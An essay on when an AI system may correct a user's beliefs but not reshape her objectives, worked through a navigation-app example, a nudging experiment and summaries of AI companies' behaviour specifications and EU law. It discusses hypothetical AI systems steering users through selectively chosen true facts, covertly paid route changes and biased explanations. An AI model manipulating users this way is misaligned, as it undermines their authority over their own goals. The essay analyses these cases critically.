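One simple rule for deciding who should change when a user and a system disagree is that the system may correct the user's factual beliefs, but should take its objectives from the user and not try to change hers. For example, if a driver wrongly thinks the coast road is quicker, her navigation app should tell her, but if the app gives scenery too little weight, she should correct the app.

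Under this rule, the app may report roadworks, disclose how much weight it gives scenery, and remind her how she rated her last five scenic trips, since all of these are facts. It may not try to make her care less about scenery. Users can also supply facts to the system. A driver in Nottingham who knew that the gate was usually open could have corrected the map.

Suppose the driver, whose weight is 3, expects the coast road to take 60 minutes, but the app has data showing a delay. With her weight and the app's data, the coast road scores −35 for a 5-minute delay, which is better than the motorway's −40, and −45 for a 15-minute delay, which is worse. Without that data, she would take the coast road in both cases, and the app, using its own weight of 1, would choose the motorway in both. Only her weight combined with the app's data gives the better route for her each time.

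### The argument and its critics

The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. The user has authority over her own ends.
2. The machine's objective is a stand-in for what she wants, so a conflict between them counts against the machine's.
3. A party that gains from agreement is a poor judge of what to tell someone about what she should want.
4. Facts do not depend on what either party wants, so the machine can know them better than she does and other people can check them.

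If all four are true, the machine should correct her beliefs and accept her corrections to its objective.

People often want things they would rather not want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences. They mention people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they didn't. A machine that served only those instincts would not be respecting such a person. But he rejects them by his own standard, so the example makes it harder to tell what he wants without giving the machine a say in what that is. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, someone who vaguely wishes he liked opera may still be better off watching football.

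The machine's objective may also be a better guide to a person than her own answer. Suppose 90% of drivers with her history have a weight of 1 and 10% have a weight of 3, and drivers name their own weight correctly nine times out of ten. If she says 3, the probability that she is right is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Her answer has raised the probability from 10% to 50% but hasn't settled the matter. The rule allows the app to tell her the fact that similar drivers tend to regret the detour. But the app has no grounds for arguing that she should care less about the sea, because the statistics only help predict what she wants.

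Some objectives were never meant to represent what the user wants. A city might have its app keep traffic away from a school, and a driver's annoyance isn't evidence that this is a mistake. The app should explain that the city set this limit and why, and the driver can complain to the city.

There is less reason to make doctors and teachers stick to facts than an AI system, although they also like people to take their advice. A patient can get a second opinion, and her doctor answers to a professional body and has not tried 50 phrasings on thousands of other patients. These are differences of degree. If an explainer had nothing to gain, it would deserve less suspicion, and the user's authority would be the only reason to limit what it says.

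Facts and wants are also hard to separate in ordinary speech. An app that calls the coast road "unsafe" reports an accident rate and implies that the rate is too high to accept. It can usually avoid that judgment by giving the rate instead. The problem looks worse under a broad definition of preference, such as that of Franklin and colleagues, who count any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. By that definition, news of roadworks changes a preference because it makes the driver dislike the coast road today, so a ban on changing preferences would rule out traffic reports. The rule proposed here protects only what the driver wants for its own sake.

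### Five test cases

A patient refuses a blood-pressure drug because she thinks it is addictive. That belief is false, so the system may correct it. She might then accept the drug, or she might say that she would rather run a higher risk of a stroke than take a pill every day. If she still refuses, the system should ask her to describe the risk herself. If she gets it right, her refusal is evidence of her priorities, and the system should change its plan. A system built to win acceptance would instead treat any continued refusal as a misunderstanding and repeat the facts in simpler words.

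The rule needs to change when the user is an employee. A delivery firm pays for its driver's time and may decide that scenery doesn't matter on its routes, so the objective should come from whoever has authority over the task. That authority does not extend to her tastes. She learns what the app maximises from the explanation "The company counts only time." The explanation "A sea view isn't worth ten minutes of anyone's day" is an attempt to change what she wants, and if it works, it will also affect the choices she makes on weekends.

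OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions from developers, who build products on the models, above those from users. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is no, followed by an argument. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the developer's instruction, and adds that some forms of intentional deception violate its usage policies. The delivery firm's honest message would be a better example to follow, because it lets the employee see whose objective she is dealing with.

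Suppose a man asks an assistant to find out where his former partner spends her evenings so that he can frighten her. The assistant should refuse, because a person's authority over his own goals does not include authority over someone else's safety. An assistant that simply took its objectives from the user would adopt his.

It is harder to say whether the assistant should also try to reform him. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI does not want to train models to obey only the instructions it thinks are good for society, because it could end up judging morality very broadly. This is a sensible reason not to build a machine that improves its users' characters. Still, it would be perverse to forbid the assistant to urge him not to hurt her. The argument against reforming users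 is most convincing for choices that mainly affect the person making them.

Some people have no settled preference to tell the system. Suppose a newcomer has never driven by the sea, and her weight is equally likely to be 0 or 3. The coast road then scores −60 or −30, which averages −45, so the motorway, at −40, is the better choice for a single trip. Over ten trips, she does better on average if she tries the coast once. If she loves it, she takes it every time and scores −300. If she doesn't, she takes the motorway for the other nine trips and scores −420. The average is −360, against −400 for ten trips on the motorway.

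That sum assumes that she already has a taste she hasn't discovered. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour often creates preference. If so, she may come to like whichever road the app suggests first. The app can't avoid influencing her, but it can offer both roads early on, describe each in terms of time and scenery, and avoid settling on a weight from her first few choices.

A user may ask for the influence that the rule forbids. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user writes that taxes are bad and challenges the model to change his mind. The approved reply argues for taxes, with the comment that the model may persuade people in most cases if they ask. That seems right, so the rule needs an exception for influence that the user requests.

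### When a change in values is legitimate

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They argue that people have preferences about both how their preferences form and which ones they end up with. Someone might be glad she enjoys running but still object if she learned that a hidden advertising campaign had given her the taste. The paper cites the philosopher Ben Colburn, who thinks that unconscious influence undermines autonomy because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. On this view, learning and deliberately working on one's own character are acceptable, but an induced addiction is not.

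Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to want influences on their preferences to be non-manipulative, meant to serve their best interests, and helpful towards their goals. These standards are reasonable for most influences, but when an influence changes the goals themselves, it is unclear whether it helps, because the user may judge that differently before and after the change.

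Another approach is to ask how the change came about, including whether the person directed it herself and whether she could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. This doesn't require first deciding whether her new values are better.

Suppose a driver who has always hurried asks her app to pick scenic roads for a month, because her friends enjoy them and she suspects she is missing something. By the end, the weight she gives to scenery has risen from 1 to 3. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration, in which a person works towards a value she does not yet fully grasp. The app helped to change the driver's objective, but she started the process, knew its purpose and could have ended it in any week.

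Now suppose a tourist board pays the app to slip longer coastal routes into her trips, and her weight rises by the same amount. She ends up with the same taste, but she did not choose the process and had no reason to stop it. Many real cases fall between these two. An app might suggest more coastal drives because she lingers over photographs of cliffs, much as a video site suggests more videos based on what people watch. She can ignore the suggestions, but she never set out to change her taste.

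The freedom to stop offers less protection than it seems to, because someone whose values are changing may lose the wish to stop. The hurried driver can guard against this by setting an end date in advance, writing down why she started, and returning to her usual settings for a week before deciding whether to continue. A change can also be legitimate without the freedom to stop. Nobody can pause halfway through becoming a parent, yet most people think the change in values it brings is legitimate. These questions are therefore a good guide to whether a change is legitimate, but they do not define legitimacy.

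With this exception, the rule allows a machine to help change a user's objective if she asks for the change, understands how the machine will make it, and can realistically end it. A line in the terms of service saying that the app "may personalise your experience" would not be enough.

### Choosing facts that favour one side

A company could obey the rule and still get the result it wants by choosing which facts to tell users. The blurred roadworks warnings worked this way because they left out which days were clear. A company can also do this when every message is exact.

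Suppose the driver doesn't know three things about today's trip to the coast. Traffic will add 6 minutes. Finding a parking space will add another 6. A new viewpoint will add 2 points of scenery, which she values at 6 minutes.

| What the app tells her | Her score for the coast road | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −30 | Coast |
| Traffic only | −36 | Coast |
| Traffic and parking | −42 | Motorway |
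| Traffic, parking and the viewpoint | −36 | Coast |

By reporting the traffic and the parking but not the viewpoint, the app gets her onto the motorway with two true and relevant facts.

A stricter version of the rule would require the facts an app selects to lead her to the choice she would make if she knew everything the app knows. The app would not have to list everything, and today it could say nothing, because she takes the coast road anyway. But it would have to test facts in combination, because neither traffic nor parking alone changes her choice, while the two together do.

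The app can apply this test only if it knows how she weighs time against scenery. If it uses a weight of 1, the coast road scores −60 with all three facts, so the motorway wins and leaving out the viewpoint looks harmless. An app with a faulty objective will therefore select the wrong facts even if its makers are honest. Until it knows her weight, it should disclose the one it uses and let her ask for the best case for the other road.

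OpenAI's 2025 Spec addresses part of the problem by forbidding models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints can count as steering. The rule covers an app that hides a viewpoint on purpose, but it may not cover one that leaves the viewpoint out because it predicts that nobody cares about it.

### Rival rules

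Several other rules could decide which influences to allow.

| Rule | What the machine may change in the user | Who judges the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and objectives | Beliefs | The user | Allows a biased choice of facts |
| No influence | Nothing | Nobody | Leaves her ignorant |
| Consent | Whatever she agreed to | The user, in advance | She may not understand what she is agreeing to |
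| Endorsement on reflection | Beliefs and values | An imagined, better-informed version of her | Somebody has to guess the answer |
| Symmetric reconciliation | Beliefs and values | Both parties | Treats the machine's objective as equal to hers |
| Biased explanations meant to help | What she pays attention to | The designer | Depends on the designer being right |

A ban on all influence would protect her from manipulation, but it would also stop the app from warning her about roadworks. Such a ban is also impossible to obey, because a recommendation alone influences people, as the trolley experiment showed. The order in which an app lists two roads may also have some effect.

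Consent is the strongest alternative, and the exception for requests is partly based on it. But people consent before they know what the change will be like. The driver who asked for a month of scenic roads had only a vague idea of what she might come to enjoy. Another driver might agree to "smarter travel tips" and find a year later that she resents every detour. Consent works better for a specific change over a limited time than as general permission.

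The rule that influence is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection resembles Tarsney's test for manipulation. It gets many cases right, including the argument about the villagers' sleep. The facts rule allows only part of that argument unless the driver asks to hear it. But Franklin and colleagues point out a circularity, since wanting to live by one's calm, informed preferences is itself a preference, and not everyone has it. Some people feel most themselves when they are excited or in love.

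There is also the practical problem that the machine usually guesses what a user would decide after reflection. OpenAI addresses this in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, a model might point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as "a decision the user has already made". The model can ask her about what it predicts, but the prediction doesn't give it permission to act.

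Symmetric reconciliation would let each side move towards the other. That is a good policy for facts, since either party may be missing some. For objectives, it treats the app as if it had tastes of its own. Averaging the driver's weight of 3 and the app's weight of 1 gives 2, at which the two roads are equally good. The driver has then given up a third of the value she placed on the sea, while the app had no preferences to give up. A company that knew the rule could also exploit it by starting the app at −1 instead of 1, since the average of −1 and 3 is 1, the weight the company wanted.

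### Biased explanations meant to help

Some researchers defend explanations that deliberately push people towards better decisions. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* takes its inspiration from libertarian paternalism, the idea that one can steer people towards good choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The system predicts what a user will decide after each possible presentation and picks the one that minimises

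expected difference between the user's decision and the AI's preferred decision

In the experiment, 51 people traded shares for 45 simulated days, starting with 1 million yen. A small robot presented reasons why the price might rise, fall or stay the same. It emphasised some reasons with a higher voice, a swinging arm and lights around its eyes. The AI's preferred trades would have earned 90,000 yen, while buying as many shares as possible at the start and holding them would have lost 32,500 yen.

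The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how they traded. Sixteen followed the AI closely and earned the most. Ten traded cautiously and came second. Fourteen broadly followed the AI but reacted too slowly when it sold. The other 11 often went against it, especially in the first half, and did worst.

The researchers see this variety as evidence that the method respects freedom of choice, but it shows little about whether people's choices were their own, because any influence short of complete control would leave some variety. The earnings are also weak evidence of a benefit. The AI's trades were profitable, so people who traded like it were bound to do well, and this analysis includes no comparison with people whose robot emphasised nothing. The researchers acknowledge that they would need an unreliable AI to find out whether users can avoid its mistakes.

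Nudging is easiest to defend in this case because everyone wanted to make money. Franklin and colleagues report that defenders of libertarian paternalism similarly require guidance to serve people's own goals and leave their ultimate aims unchanged. A navigation app with a weight of 1 would fail this requirement, because the same formula would select whichever emphasis got the driver onto the motorway and count the loss of her sea view as a success.

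Biased explanations are worth considering when the system's objective has passed an independent check and the user has agreed to receive them. For example, an app that reads an urgent flood warning in a louder voice biases a driver's attention, but few drivers would mind.

### What companies and the law require

OpenAI's current Spec comes close to the facts-and-objectives rule, though its purpose is broader. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the change was made because models are taking on more consequential tasks. They therefore need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining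 faithful to human intent and oversight.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not infer that they want one just because they seem likely to enjoy hearing it.

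The Spec also covers how a model learns what users want. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not store a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Preferences it infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If a driver asks for the fastest route because she is late for a meeting, her app should therefore not stop suggesting the coastal route the following week. If she asks how the app used her history, it should answer fully and correctly.

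Mowshowitz reports that models must also support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and should flag signs of their own misalignment. This matches the half of the rule about correcting the machine, but it does not put the user in charge of the correction. OpenAI and the developer still rank above the user, as in the earlier version. A driver can tell a chatbot that she cares about scenery, but a developer can instruct it to recommend the motorway anyway.

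OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. An angry email is one of the easier cases, because most people know they might regret sending it.

Anthropic's Claude constitution, published in January 2026, depends more on character and judgement. It lets Claude appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also treats any influence Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. These standards allow more than a facts-only rule, since they would permit an honest appeal on behalf of the sleepless villagers. They restrict how a model influences people more than which part of them it influences.

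European law sets a minimum standard. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which would have banned subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it covers systems that materially distort behaviour even if nobody intended this. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, is limited to techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A driver's loss of a sea view will not meet that threshold, however many times it happens.

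The Act's transparency duties are even narrower for this purpose. Article 50, which took effect in August 2026 under the Act's timetable, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The driver already knows that her navigation app is software, but she needs to know that it counts a point of scenery as one minute.

### Design conditions

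A company could build the amended rule into the app in several ways. None of the experiments described so far tested all of the rule's conditions together, and most of the evidence for the individual conditions is indirect.

| Condition | In the driver's app | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Label the kind of change an explanation seeks | Mark roadworks as "traffic news" and the scenery weight as "our setting, which you can change" | Untested |
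| Offer to correct the machine first | Ask about her weight before making a case for the motorway | Partly tested. Explanations improved people's corrections in the scouting game and in the robot-arm study, but the researchers supplied the priorities |
| Do not reward the explainer for acceptance | Reward explanations that help her predict what the app will do | Simulations show harm from rewarding approval, but did not test this alternative |
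| Select facts by the user's weights | Mention the viewpoint along with the traffic and parking | Untested. An instruction to be accurate reduced misleading persuasion but did not prevent it |
| Keep a dated record of what she wanted | Save the weight she gave before using the app, and show it to her later | Untested as a safeguard |

Labels would be easy to add, but a company could abuse them by presenting its own preferences as "traffic news". An auditor could check for this by changing how much weight the app gives scenery and seeing whether any of the "news" changes.

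Asking for a correction first matters because, if the app gives reasons for taking the motorway before it asks the driver how much she values scenery, those reasons may already have influenced her answer.

Instead of rewarding acceptance, the company could show the driver two unfamiliar roads, ask which one the app would recommend, and give the explanation a point if she answered correctly. The app could raise its score by revealing its weight, but it would gain nothing directly from lowering hers. Vasileiou and colleagues measured comprehension in a broadly similar way, though they did not train a system on it. An app could exploit this reward by always recommending the motorway, which would make it very easy to predict. The company would therefore have to score the quality of the routes separately, using the weight she gave before the explanation.

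A driver who had to confirm her values before every trip would soon tap any answer to dismiss the question. The app can avoid this by asking only when the answer could change its recommendation. If it estimates that her weight on scenery is between 1 and 3, it should ask about the original trip, because the coast road is better only if the weight is above 2. If another road has 10 points of scenery and takes 5 minutes longer than the motorway, it is better at any weight above 0.5, so the app can recommend it without asking.
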